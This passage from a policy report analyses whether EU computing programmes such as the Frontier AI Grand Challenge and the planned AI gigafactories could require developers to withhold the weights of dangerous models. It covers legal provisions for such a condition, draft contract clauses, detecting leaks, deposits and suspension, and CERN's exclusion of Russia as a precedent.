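| Large AI Grand Challenge (2023–24) | €250,000 and 2 million processor hours for each of four winners | An open model for non-commercial use, or published findings | Yes, if it publishes findings |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Open weights and architecture | No |
| Free access under Article 12b(11) | Computing time, amount not stated | An "open" model, widely available in Europe | Unclear, because "open" is undefined |

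Requirements outside the EU are harder to establish. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) sorts public AI programmes by who provides the service. In some, including the IndiaAI Mission and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), governments contract private companies to supply models and computing. In others, including Japan's ABCI supercomputer, the state provides the service itself. The paper gives no access terms for any of these programmes, so it does not show whether Indian or American users must publish their weights.

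Open models trained on public machines are easier to find. BLOOM, a large multilingual model, was trained on a French public supercomputer. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, which they had trained on the centre's Alps machine, along with its training data and code. But the teams that trained these models wanted to publish them, so these examples do not show whether other users of the same machines must publish theirs. A condition restricting release would matter only for users who want to publish something dangerous.

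### Why public funders want openness

The simplest argument for openness is that taxpayers who fund a model should be able to use it, and no company should be able to take it away. Tan and colleagues observe that well-funded private companies trained all the strongest open models. In May 2025, people were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2, both from non-profit groups. Meta could stop publishing its models or tighten its licence at any time, and public funding would keep open models coming if it did.

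However, they do not think publishing weights is enough, because someone still has to adapt, run and maintain the model, and few people have the machines or the skill. They compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide. So they want public money to pay for running and adapting models too, under institutions that answer to the public. They also want private companies to make commitments on safety as well as openness.

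A public facility that kept a dangerous model's weights private but served the model to everyone on fair terms would meet much, but not all, of this demand. Tan and colleagues argue that cheap commercial chatbots are not enough because "access is not governance", and a provider can withdraw its service at any time. A public provider can do that too, though citizens have more say over it.

The argument from independence is harder to accommodate. Clubic says EUROPA's purpose is to provide a model that nobody can cut off. It cites the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreign nationals, and the staggered launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Such decisions could affect courts, hospitals and ministries that rely on a model abroad. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said when announcing the award that openness,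 trust and strategic autonomy were at its core.

Publishing a model's weights protects its users very well against a foreign government, because the government can't recall them. People who worry about misuse are alarmed for the same reason, so no form of open release can completely satisfy both them and people who want independence. But European independence only requires that European institutions hold copies. The EU could give a dangerous model to several member states and let each of them serve it to its own hospitals and ministries. Protecting Europe from a foreign supplier this way would take a few dozen copies at most. Each copy would need guarding against theft, and a small country might wonder whether the larger ones would let it use its copy freely.

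Openness also helps science, although the weights matter less here than one might expect. To reproduce a model from scratch, other researchers need its training data and code, and many supposedly open models are released without them. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build language models, counts a model as truly open only if its data, documentation, code and evaluation metrics are public. A facility could publish all of these and keep the weights. Withholding the weights would then be a weaker restraint, since anyone with enough computing could repeat the training, including a wealthy state but not most criminals.

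Researchers who want to examine a finished model need some access to its weights, but they don't need to download them. Tan and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that hosts open models on shared machines, where researchers can inspect and alter the models' workings without buying hardware. A facility could offer the same service for a model it had not published. It would have to limit what researchers could copy out and closely supervise some experiments, such as removing a model's safeguards to study them.

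Open release also saves the funder money, because users find and pay for their own machines. If the developer withholds the weights, it or the facility must provide the machines instead. Sharka argues that Europe already has enough computing to train a frontier model, because training takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of users. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) concedes that serving so many people would demand "massive new infrastructure", which the company would spread across all 27 member states. An offer of computing in return for not releasing weights might therefore have to cover running the model, possibly for years, as well as training it.

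### Release by demonstrated safety

In a July 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues, who want release to depend on demonstrated safety, propose tiers of openness that would preserve most of what these defenders value. National AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would have to assess their models against them before release. The assessment could take the form of a "safety case", the format favoured by the UK's AI Security Institute, which sets out precise claims about a model's safety, the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them.

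Most models would pass and remain open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it. The report compares this to the UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP, which give vetted scientists access to medical and genetic data. For other models, the developer could provide a "sandbox", an isolated environment where people can experiment with the model without obtaining its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. The report acknowledges that most of the world would then have no access to them, and suggests this may be the safest course.

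The download for approved researchers is the weakest part of the scheme. A leak of medical records mainly harms the people in them, and the database's operators can tighten the rules afterwards, but a leak of model weights has the same result as open release. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week. For models above a release threshold, the sandbox looks like the only tier that would reliably prevent the weights from being released.

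The proposal also needs thresholds that do not yet exist. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model, and they expect formal international standards to arrive too slowly. They note that Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They admit that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so outsiders could tell little about whether DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous.

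Experts can disagree about danger even within one field. The same report compares American studies of AI and biological weapons by the National Academies of Sciences and RAND. Both found that current systems could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but they conveyed very different levels of urgency. The National Academies study looked mainly at specialised design tools, and the RAND study at general language models. A programme that made access to computing depend on a biological threshold would have to choose between such assessments, and applicants would dispute its choice.

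Better technical safeguards might eventually allow more models to be open. Researchers are working on models that resist attempts to remove their defences, encryption that lets only authorised users modify a model, and ways to make a model forget only its dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues consider all of these immature. A facility could set aside some of its computing for this research, which would appeal to developers who dislike closed models but accept that some models are dangerous.

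### Open below a threshold, private above it

A public programme could combine openness and restraint in a single rule. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, for example, could have required the winner to publish its model unless independent testers found it above a stated threshold. A winner whose model was above the threshold would have had to keep the weights private and serve the model to European authorities, researchers and companies. The rule would have changed nothing for models below the threshold. It would also have fitted the requirement of wide availability in Article 12b(11), on the looser reading of "open".

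The rule would apply mostly to the projects that the EU most wants to be open. The Commission already has plenty of small open models and created this competition to get a large one. The threshold would have to be high enough not to defeat that purpose, but low enough that the rule still applies to some projects.

One solution is to require developers to withhold a new model's weights only if it would give attackers substantially more help than models already available for download. EUROPA might then publish freely, since its model would be compared with Large 4 and anything else released by 2027. But the threshold would rise whenever any developer in the world released a stronger model. A fixed limit avoids this, but it would eventually stop European developers from publishing models equivalent to those anyone could already download from elsewhere.

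The rule would also reverse the developer's incentives. A condition on release is normally a burden, but a developer that must publish its weights in return for computing would benefit from permission to withhold them. A company that had trained a model at public expense could hope that the testers would call it dangerous, because it could then sell access to a model that its competitors could not copy. Domyn already sells proprietary products to large organisations, so this arrangement might suit it. The testers would therefore have to be independent of both the developer and the Commission, which would want its funding to produce an open model. The contract would also have to limit what the developer could charge for access, or give the EU a share of the income.

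These problems seem manageable. Funders in other fields attach conditions on price and ownership to their grants, and the 2023 competition let winners keep their models. A programme could start by requiring users to test models before publication and to pause if the results were alarming. This would be useful even without an agreed threshold.

Such a rule could not restrain the developer's other work. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge covers only the model that the winner trains with public computing. Domyn could withhold that model as required, then train another on its own 5,760 chips and publish it. Only a full release condition, which also covers models trained without public support, would prevent this. That condition would be much more demanding than any the EU's competitions have set, and many developers would probably not accept it in exchange for 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity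 for a year.

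## Who can use an EU AI gigafactory, and where could a condition on release be written?

The planned AI gigafactories would give the EU far more computing to offer than the machines behind the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. European and foreign companies will be able to use them, and EU law lets several bodies set the terms of use. Most of these powers exist to protect Europe from hostile or unreliable foreigners. They are an imperfect basis for a condition on releasing model weights, because a developer that is neither hostile nor unreliable can still publish a dangerous model.

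### Seven sites under private management

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia of companies, investors and public bodies to bid to build and run up to seven gigafactories, four medium and three large. The sites are expected to be in at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each consortium needs a coordinator under EU control, though foreign companies may join as partners. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

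EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets the bidding deadline at 3 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones, instead of the original 12 November. EuroHPC announced the February deadline on 5 November, to give member states time to complete their budgets and commit money. It did not change the content of the call documents, so the rules on users still apply. EuroHPC's June schedule allowed about seven weeks between the close of bidding and the award. On that schedule, it would choose the medium sites in late March 2027. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to get ready, so some medium sites might not open until autumn 2028.

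Under this call, the EU and the member states commit to buying computing time at these sites at an agreed price for five years, although the Regulation would also have let EuroHPC own part of the machines. The consortium pays for construction and sells the rest of the capacity. An owner can apply a release condition to everyone who uses its machines, but a customer can normally apply one only to the time it has bought. To bind the site's other users, EuroHPC has to put the condition into its contract with the consortium.

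### Public time and commercial capacity

The EU's share of the computing time is for users who live, or are established or located, in a member state or an associated country. An associated country is a state outside the EU that has joined one of three EU funding programmes: Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility. Access is free for public bodies, for companies' research under certain EU programmes, and for innovation by small and growing firms. The eligibility rules concern location, not ownership, so on their face they allow the European subsidiary of an American or Chinese developer to apply.

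Member states buy a separate share, and each manages and allocates its own, according to a question-and-answer note from EuroHPC JU. They may also resell it, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a June presentation for bidders that has no legal force. If the final contract keeps this right, France could offer Mistral computing time in return for not releasing the weights of its most capable models, even if other states did not adopt the same policy. However, a discount for one company could count as State aid, which EU law restricts.

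The consortium sells everything else commercially. EuroHPC has described the eligible customers in three ways. Under its June presentation, users could come only from "like-minded countries", under the same conditions as bidders. The July launch statement mentions users resident in EuroHPC's participating states. But EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which set out the call in detail, describe a gigafactory as "open to a global user base", subject to screening.

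The Regulation takes precedence over all three. Article 12b(17)(e) requires non-Union users to meet the same eligibility conditions as foreign members of a consortium. The "global user base" therefore probably covers many countries but not all.

The July list of countries whose companies may bid includes the United States, the UK, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates. It leaves out China, home of DeepSeek and other developers of open models. Agence Europe describes the foreign countries on the list as "countries sharing the same values", though they include Egypt and Qatar as well as Norway. For a release condition, shared values matter less than whether a country has developers that might publish their weights. A Chinese developer that cannot use a gigafactory has no access to lose by publishing its weights.

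### Where a release condition could go

Under the Regulation, a condition on release could be written in four places. They differ in who would have to agree to the condition and how many users it would apply to.

| Provision | Who decides | Whom a condition would bind | Does the stated purpose cover releasing weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the EU's access time, Article 12b(14)–(15) | EuroHPC's Governing Board | Everyone who uses the EU's share | Probably, because the power is general |
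| Cooperation Agreement, Article 2(3h) | EuroHPC and a third country | That country, and its companies through the eligibility rules | Possibly, as a term of eligibility |
| Hosting agreement, Article 12b(17)(e) | EuroHPC and the consortium's coordinator | The operator, and through it non-Union users of the whole site | Only if release threatens the EU's strategic interests |
| Prior approval, Article 12b(18)(a) | The site's public governance body | The operator, for one foreign customer at a time | Only where that customer raises such a concern |

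The Governing Board, made up of the Commission and the participating states, has the clearest power to impose a condition on release. It determines "the conditions of the Union's access time", and the Regulation does not limit what those conditions can cover. The Board must also ensure that access "is granted to" eligible users, but a company would have a weak argument that this entitles it to computing without further promises. The Board cannot give time to every eligible user, and its power to set conditions would be of little use if it could not add any to the eligibility rules.

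Proportionality is a more serious difficulty, because EU bodies may not impose burdens beyond what their aim requires. The Board could easily justify a rule about models that a company trained with public computing time, but a full release condition also has to cover models that the company trained elsewhere with its own money, which would be harder to justify. A high enough threshold would reconcile the condition with the free access for open models under Article 12b(11).

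The Board could begin with a few large projects, since it may write special rules for work that is strategic for the EU or related to security. The tender specifications ask each consortium to make its best efforts to provide one undivided block of machines for a very large training run when the public buyers need it. A frontier developer would value that more than scattered hours. The public purchase also includes ready-made services, such as access to models that the gigafactory hosts, so a developer could keep its weights private and still serve its model to European ministries and small firms from the same site.

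A Cooperation Agreement looks most like an international bargain. The Council of the European Union defines it as an agreement between EuroHPC and a third country on how companies under that country's control may join consortia and use gigafactories. EuroHPC could make all of a country's companies eligible on condition that the government stops them from publishing models above a threshold. Or it could admit only companies that each promise not to publish such models, which would not require the government to pass a law.

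No dedicated Cooperation Agreement is publicly known to be in force or under negotiation, and EuroHPC has made one largely unnecessary for this call. The tender specifications count several existing arrangements as Cooperation Agreements, including the EU's Digital Partnerships and Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI. Membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is also enough to qualify. A government whose companies are already eligible would gain little by signing a new agreement that restricts what those companies publish.

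That leaves the EU with leverage mainly over countries that are not on the list, such as China, Indonesia and South Africa. Even for them, the reward would be modest, because an agreement could let their companies buy commercial capacity but the EU's own share would stay closed to users outside the member states and associated countries. EuroHPC says its present generous terms set no precedent for later calls, so it could ask for more then.

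A release condition could apply most widely if it were in the hosting agreement, which governs the whole site. For this call, the agreement is a framework contract of six and a half years between EuroHPC and the consortium's coordinator. Its conditions for non-Union users must match those for foreign consortium members, which concern where a company is established and whether its involvement threatens the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. To add a release condition, EuroHPC would have to argue that publishing certain models is such a threat. That argument is plausible for a model that makes cyberattacks easier, but it applies just as well when a European company publishes the model.

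A neighbouring provision, Article 12b(17)(f), requires the hosting agreement to set detailed conditions for "Union users" as well, so EuroHPC could write the same rule for both groups. Even then, the rule would be hard to reconcile with how EuroHPC presents the gigafactories to European industry. Under the tender specifications, users should be certain that their proprietary models "remain under their exclusive control and governance". EuroHPC is concerned there with interference by foreign courts and governments, but a company that could not publish its own model might reasonably think it lacked exclusive control.

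The public governance body could set a condition on release case by case. It consists of one representative of the Commission and one from each national authority that buys time at the site. It must approve in advance any access agreement with a third-country entity that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security. If a foreign developer had announced that it would publish a very capable model, the body could ask the developer to agree to withhold the weights before it approved access.

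This would work badly as a general policy. Developers could not know in advance what promise a body would demand, and European companies would be exempt. Each gigafactory would also have its own body, with different states represented. If one body required a release condition and another did not, a developer could use the site that did not.

An operator could also add a release condition to its own terms of sale, and nothing in the Regulation obviously prevents this. But the condition would drive customers to other cloud providers, so a private consortium has little reason to add one unless a public buyer pays it to.

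### A customer behind an American cloud

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi wants to train a large model and publish the weights. It cannot use the EU's share directly, because the United Arab Emirates is not an associated country. Instead it goes to an American cloud provider that rents part of a gigafactory.

EuroHPC welcomes such providers as "anchor customers", whose large purchases help a new site to cover its costs. These customers may run their own services on the capacity they rent, and EuroHPC exempts those services from the sovereignty rules that otherwise keep a gigafactory's data and management under EU jurisdiction.

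The exemption does not cover customer screening. The tender specifications require the gigafactory to screen the final users of all its capacity "without exception", including capacity that a cloud provider resells. The Emirati company passes the nationality test because its country is on the list. If the screening raises a concern about European security, the case should go to the public governance body. The Regulation refers only to "access agreements with entities from third countries", which leaves some doubt about whether a contract between a cloud provider and its customer counts. But if such contracts didn't count, any foreign company could avoid approval by using a middleman.

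The US government could in principle also impose a release condition on every gigafactory with American chips, whatever EuroHPC preferred. According to the June presentation, a consortium that buys American chips must comply with any restrictions the United States places on their use. This is likely to affect most of the sites, because the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for them. No US release condition is known, and European governments would probably resent one.

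None of these checks covers whether the company will publish its weights. If EuroHPC added one that did, the company's promise would depend on three contracts: between EuroHPC and the operator, the operator and the cloud provider, and the provider and the company. The operator would have no contract with the company, so if the company published its weights, the operator would have to press the cloud provider, one of its largest customers, to close the company's account. The provider could instead move the company to a data centre outside Europe. A release condition is easier to enforce when a public buyer gives the computing directly to the developer.

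A company in Shenzhen would fail the nationality test, so EuroHPC would not need to ask it about releasing weights. Its subsidiary in Singapore, a country on the list, would be a harder case. The rules for consortium members depend mainly on where a company is established, while the definition of a Cooperation Agreement depends on who controls the company. EuroHPC would need to decide which test applies to users, or a Chinese parent could obtain the computing through its subsidiary and publish the model itself.

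### Europeans first

Switzerland had reason to fear that it would be shut out of the gigafactories. It cannot host a site, no Swiss-controlled company can coordinate a consortium, and the Regulation allows EuroHPC to restrict foreign participants on strategic grounds. In 2021 the EU had also refused to let it join Horizon Europe as an associated country after talks on their wider relationship broke down, and Switzerland regained full access only several years later.

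The July call nevertheless lists Switzerland as eligible, and Swiss users also qualify for the EU's share as long as Switzerland is associated with one of the three programmes. Switzerland could release model weights too, as Apertus showed. While the Swiss were worried about exclusion, the EU could have offered them secure access in return for restraint in releasing more capable models. It has now admitted them without asking for this, and a threat to remove them would look like bad faith. The Horizon dispute shows that the EU is willing to tie access to research to a political demand, but much of the harm fell on researchers who had no part in it.

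Many European companies would like the gigafactories to be more exclusive. In a March 2026 letter, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband and the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz asked for clear priority for European users (KI Bundesverband, 2026). They argued that it would be inconsistent to give publicly funded capacity to non-European entities, especially the very large cloud companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. They also wanted EuroHPC to reject any consortium that such companies control.

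EuroHPC adopted only part of what the letter asked for. It keeps the coordinator under European control but lets the big cloud companies rent capacity, because they can make a site viable early on. Bidders must then show how and when they will open the site to more European customers. The letter's argument is strong for computing time bought with public money and weaker for capacity that private investors pay for and need to sell. Even so, the public commitment to buy time makes their investment much safer.

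Neither European start-ups nor gigafactory operators have much reason to support a bargain with outsiders. The start-ups want the subsidised time for themselves, and the operators want customers who pay full price. A minister who agreed to the bargain would have to explain why a company in Toronto gets cheap European computing while one in Leipzig waits. The true reason would be that the Canadian company might otherwise publish a dangerous model, which sounds uncomfortably like giving in to a threat.

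A condition that applied only to foreign users would be easier to get adopted. European companies would be unlikely to object to an extra rule for their competitors, and the provisions on hosting agreements and prior approval already treat foreign users differently. But the condition would not stop Mistral, Domyn and the other European developers who value a gigafactory most from publishing their weights. It would also have little effect on most foreign developers, because they can rent computing elsewhere.

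### When a condition could still be added

EuroHPC has little time left to add a release condition to the first contracts. Bidders accept the model framework contract when they submit their tenders, and EU procurement law limits substantial changes to it afterwards. To bind every user of a site from the start, EuroHPC would probably have to amend the call documents before bidding closes and extend the deadlines again.

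The second phase, when the sites expand, may be a better opportunity to add a condition on release. EuroHPC plans separate contracts for this phase, with money from the EU budget that begins in 2028. The tender specifications make this money depend on, among other things, the creation of a successor to EuroHPC, which will require new legislation. Governments could include an explicit release condition in that legislation for both European and foreign users. They would then not have to stretch rules about foreign interference to cover release.

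The Governing Board can set conditions for the EU's share before the first sites open, without waiting for the second phase. That gives it perhaps until 2028 to choose a threshold and find out whether any developer would accept the conditions.

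## What would members promise, and what would happen if one broke the promise?

EuroHPC, or any other funder, would have to settle much more than a threshold before it could put a release condition into a contract. A first draft might read:

1. The member will not release a covered model, and neither will any company it controls.
2. A covered model is one that independent testers place above the capability threshold, wherever the member trained it. The member will submit every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing for testing before release.
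3. To release a model is to give its weights, or anything from which someone could reconstruct them, to a person or body that has not made the same promise.
4. The promise covers each model until the testers find that an equally capable one is freely available. It continues for two years after the member's access ends.
5. A member that loses control of a covered model's weights will tell the facility within three days.
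6. If a member breaks the promise, the facility will suspend its access and keep its deposit.

Lawyers would lengthen all six clauses, and a developer could reasonably object to any of them.

### Who signs

A company is the natural signatory because it usually decides whether to publish a model's weights, and a court can enforce the contract against it. However, its founders can leave and train their next model at a new firm, and its parent can publish through a subsidiary that never signed. The first clause covers companies that the member controls, but it can't bind people who have left.

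A state can legislate for everyone in its territory, but the United States and China, which have the most potential releasers, show little sign of wanting to restrict releases. On 4 August 2026 the White House told American AI companies that it would not subject their Chinese rivals' open models to its new safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Some officials had considered restricting such models, and the technology industry objected. In July the United States and China had joined 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", as The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports. That phrase is vague enough to include withholding a dangerous model, but it does not commit any government to doing so.

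The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that a serious incident would turn the public in both countries against open models, so both governments have reason to agree on rules before one happens. Even so, a state that signed on behalf of its companies would need something close to a ban on open release above the threshold. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open models, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

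If a state signs for its companies, one company's breach can also lead to a penalty for all of them. If France signed and a start-up in Lyon published a covered model's weights, the facility would have to either exclude Mistral, which had done nothing wrong, or leave the breach unpunished. It seems better for each company to sign for itself and for its government to promise only that its courts will enforce the company's promise. Where a state institute trains the model, the state would have to sign as the developer.

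### Which models the promise covers

Training compute is the easiest threshold to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. But the limit would have to fall as methods improve, and it is unclear whose compute should count. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A company that adapts another developer's model may use little compute of its own, so the rule would have to include the compute used to train the original.

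Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but a model's score can understate what others will do with it. The Wire China notes that researchers have improved open models on a limited computing budget and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. Testers would therefore have to train the model further, as an attacker might, before scoring it. They would also need to check that the file a member publishes is the one they tested.

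Under the draft, computing determines which models need testing, and the test results determine which ones the member must withhold. The draft requires independent testers because a company's own assurances are hard to check. Özcan and colleagues found that outsiders could not verify whether developers followed their published safety frameworks. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework.

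### Models trained elsewhere, and the chips that access sets free

A facility could avoid most of these arguments by applying the promise only to models that members train on its machines. It would know how much computing each training run had used, and it could test each model before the weights left the facility. Members would also have little reason to object to a condition on models trained at public expense.

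But using the facility frees a member's own chips for other work. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and plans to train two models, selling access to the first and publishing the second. Each model would occupy all of its chips for four months, so training both would take eight months. If the facility lends it another 10,000 chips for the first model, it can train both at once and publish the open one four months sooner. The company would keep its promise, because it wouldn't release the model trained at the facility, but public money would have sped up the kind of release the funders wanted to prevent.

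Foreign aid has the same problem when a grant for schools lets a government spend its own school budget on weapons. The link can be more direct with AI, because the company could use the model it trained at the facility to generate training data for its model at home.

Covering every model the member trains would close this gap. Getting the company to agree would be harder, but enforcing the promise would not be much harder. To check whether the company had published a model, the facility would only have to test the published file, which anyone can download, rather than inspect the company's data centre.

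### What counts as release

A public download clearly counts as a release, but a copy licensed to a bank or government that must keep its data in-house is harder to classify. A ban on all transfers would end such licensing for the most capable models, while a general exception for licensed copies would let a member give the weights to anyone who accepted the licence terms. The draft allows transfers only to recipients who make the same promise. A facility could also limit the number of recipients and require them to secure the weights.

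Each additional copy still increases the risk of a leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a Mistral model that the company had not published. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's skill without containing its weights. A ban on publishing any model made this way would block many harmless ones, so the facility should test the smaller model separately and let the member publish it if it falls below the threshold.

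This approach also avoids having to prove where a model came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a model's training history among the things people may want to know but cannot learn by checking the public product. Customers could also distil a member's model by paying to use it and collecting its answers. The facility could require the member to limit bulk collection, but treating every customer's model as the member's own release would be unfair.

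### How long the promise lasts

A promise to withhold a model's weights forever would probably go further than safety requires. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If that gap holds, attackers will usually be able to download an open model comparable to the withheld one within a year, so withholding it any longer will achieve little.

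But the gap could widen if the bargain recruited the best developers of open models and left weaker ones to catch up. The draft therefore has no fixed date, and the testers decide when an equally capable model is available. A member that wanted to publish would then have reason to hope that someone else published an equally capable model first.

The promise must also outlast the member's access. Otherwise a company could finish its last training run, let its contract lapse and publish the weights the next day. Two more years should be long enough for most models to fall well behind the frontier. An AI company is unlikely to commit for seven years, as CERN's founding members did. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first seven years, and a member that gives notice now remains one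 until the end of the following financial year.

### Finding a breach, and finding the culprit

When a member publishes a model under its own name, the facility only has to test it. According to The Wire China, researchers anywhere can inspect open models without the trust or specialised infrastructure that closed ones require. This makes an open release much easier to check than compliance with rules on how companies develop and use AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes more than 20 mechanisms, in six layers, for checking such rules. The facility would need tools of that kind mainly to detect secret transfers, such as a member passing weights to a friendly army. The same paper warns that checks on public products do not reveal non-public uses.

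Responsibility is much harder to establish when weights appear anonymously on a file-sharing network. The configuration files may identify the model, as Rakuten's did, but not who took the weights. The culprit could be a thief, an employee, a careless customer, or the member itself, hoping to avoid the penalty for publishing. A developer can put a different hidden mark in each copy to show which one leaked, although further training may erase the mark. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark.

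Most companies would gain little from staging a leak, because open release brings a company publicity and customers only if people know who released the model. A state that wanted to help an ally or hurt a competitor would need the credit less, so the facility should be more suspicious of a leak from a state institute.

A staged leak would usually need accomplices, and some of them might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and notes strong precedent for them. A reward for reporting a staged leak would cost the facility little compared with its chips. Regular security audits would also help investigators judge whether an outsider could plausibly have broken in. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain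 frontier development and deployment in ways independent auditors can check.

The facility must still decide how to treat a member whose weights really were stolen. If it punished every leak, including thefts, members would invest heavily in security and could not escape a penalty by falsely claiming theft. But a company that discovered a theft would have good reason not to report it, and defenders would lose days or weeks to prepare. If the facility punished only deliberate leaks, members would report thefts more readily but might take too little care to prevent them.

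If a member's model weights are stolen, the best compromise is probably to punish poor security and late reporting, but not the theft itself. A member that had passed its last security audit and reported the theft within three days would keep its access. The member should have to prove that it met this standard, since it holds most of the evidence. A second theft within a few years could lead to suspension whatever the cause, because the facility would have reason to doubt the member's honesty or competence.

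### What the facility can take away

A penalty is useful mainly as a deterrent, since it cannot undo a release. Let *V* be the value of the access a member still expects, *D* its deposit, *p* the chance that investigators trace a release to it, and *G* what it would gain by publishing. If it cares only about money, it will keep its promise as long as

*p* × (*V* + *D*) > *G*.

Suppose publishing would earn a company €50 million. If it publishes under its own name, it is certain to be caught (*p* is 1), and the prospect of losing €200 million of future access will deter it. In the last month of its contract, the value of its remaining access, *V*, is close to zero, so the deposit must exceed €50 million. If the company could then leak the weights anonymously with a one-in-four chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed €200 million, although the company would probably gain less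 from an anonymous leak.

Most start-ups couldn't set aside €50 million, but they could buy a guarantee from a bank or an insurer. An insurer would want to inspect their security measures before setting a price. A state that publishes weights for strategic reasons may not care about the money.

Suspension can take effect within hours because the facility controls the machines. It is most useful before publication, so members should have to give perhaps 30 days' notice before releasing any large model. The facility could then suspend access and negotiate while the weights were still private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that trade restrictions can work only at the right chokepoints.

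Expulsion is a poor response to a first breach. The expelled member keeps the model, and once it has lost its access and deposit, it has no financial reason to withhold the next model's weights. A long suspension with a way to regain access would preserve some influence over what the member releases.

### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

CERN's break with Russia in 2024 shows how slowly a shared laboratory can exclude a participant. Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. About 1,000 scientists from those institutes worked there before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

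The Council, where CERN's member states vote, acted quickly at first. On 8 March it suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. On 25 March it stopped granting contracts to new people from Russian institutes and endorsed suspending exchanges of money, materials and staff, as CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records. In June it declared that it intended to end the agreement when it expired in 2024, but would keep watching events, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022).

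CERN's members did not take the deciding vote until 15 December 2023. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that 17 of the 23 members voted in a secret ballot to end cooperation with Russia. Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes if abstentions counted against it. The cooperation agreement ended on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine.

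Part of the delay came from the form of the agreement. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023), and the Council chose to let this one run out. The Council also worried about the consequences, since CERN's managers had told it that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. In October 2023 it postponed the decision so that it could further consider what would happen to the people affected.

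CERN continued to work with Russian scientists employed by institutes elsewhere, and about 90 people found jobs at such institutes in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

The largest exception was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation near Moscow funded mostly by Russia. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end its agreement with JINR, three fewer than needed, so the agreement continued, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). JINR scientists already working at CERN could stay, but JINR could not send new ones.

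Excluding Russia was costly for CERN and may not have troubled the Russian government much. Physics Today reports that CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs, and equipment worth 50 million that Russia had planned to contribute. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads Russia's Kurchatov Institute and is close to Vladimir Putin, called the break a "gift" because trained specialists would come home. An AI developer that lost access to the shared computing would likewise keep its engineers and what they had learned.

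CERN's Council was responding to a war, not to a breach of the laboratory's rules. An AI facility could act faster, because its members would have agreed to the penalty in advance. But a developer that kept its access for 33 months after a breach could train several generations of models, so access should lapse unless members vote to renew it. Under such a rule at CERN, the 13 votes against JINR would have been more than enough to end its agreement.

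### When the accused is a major funder

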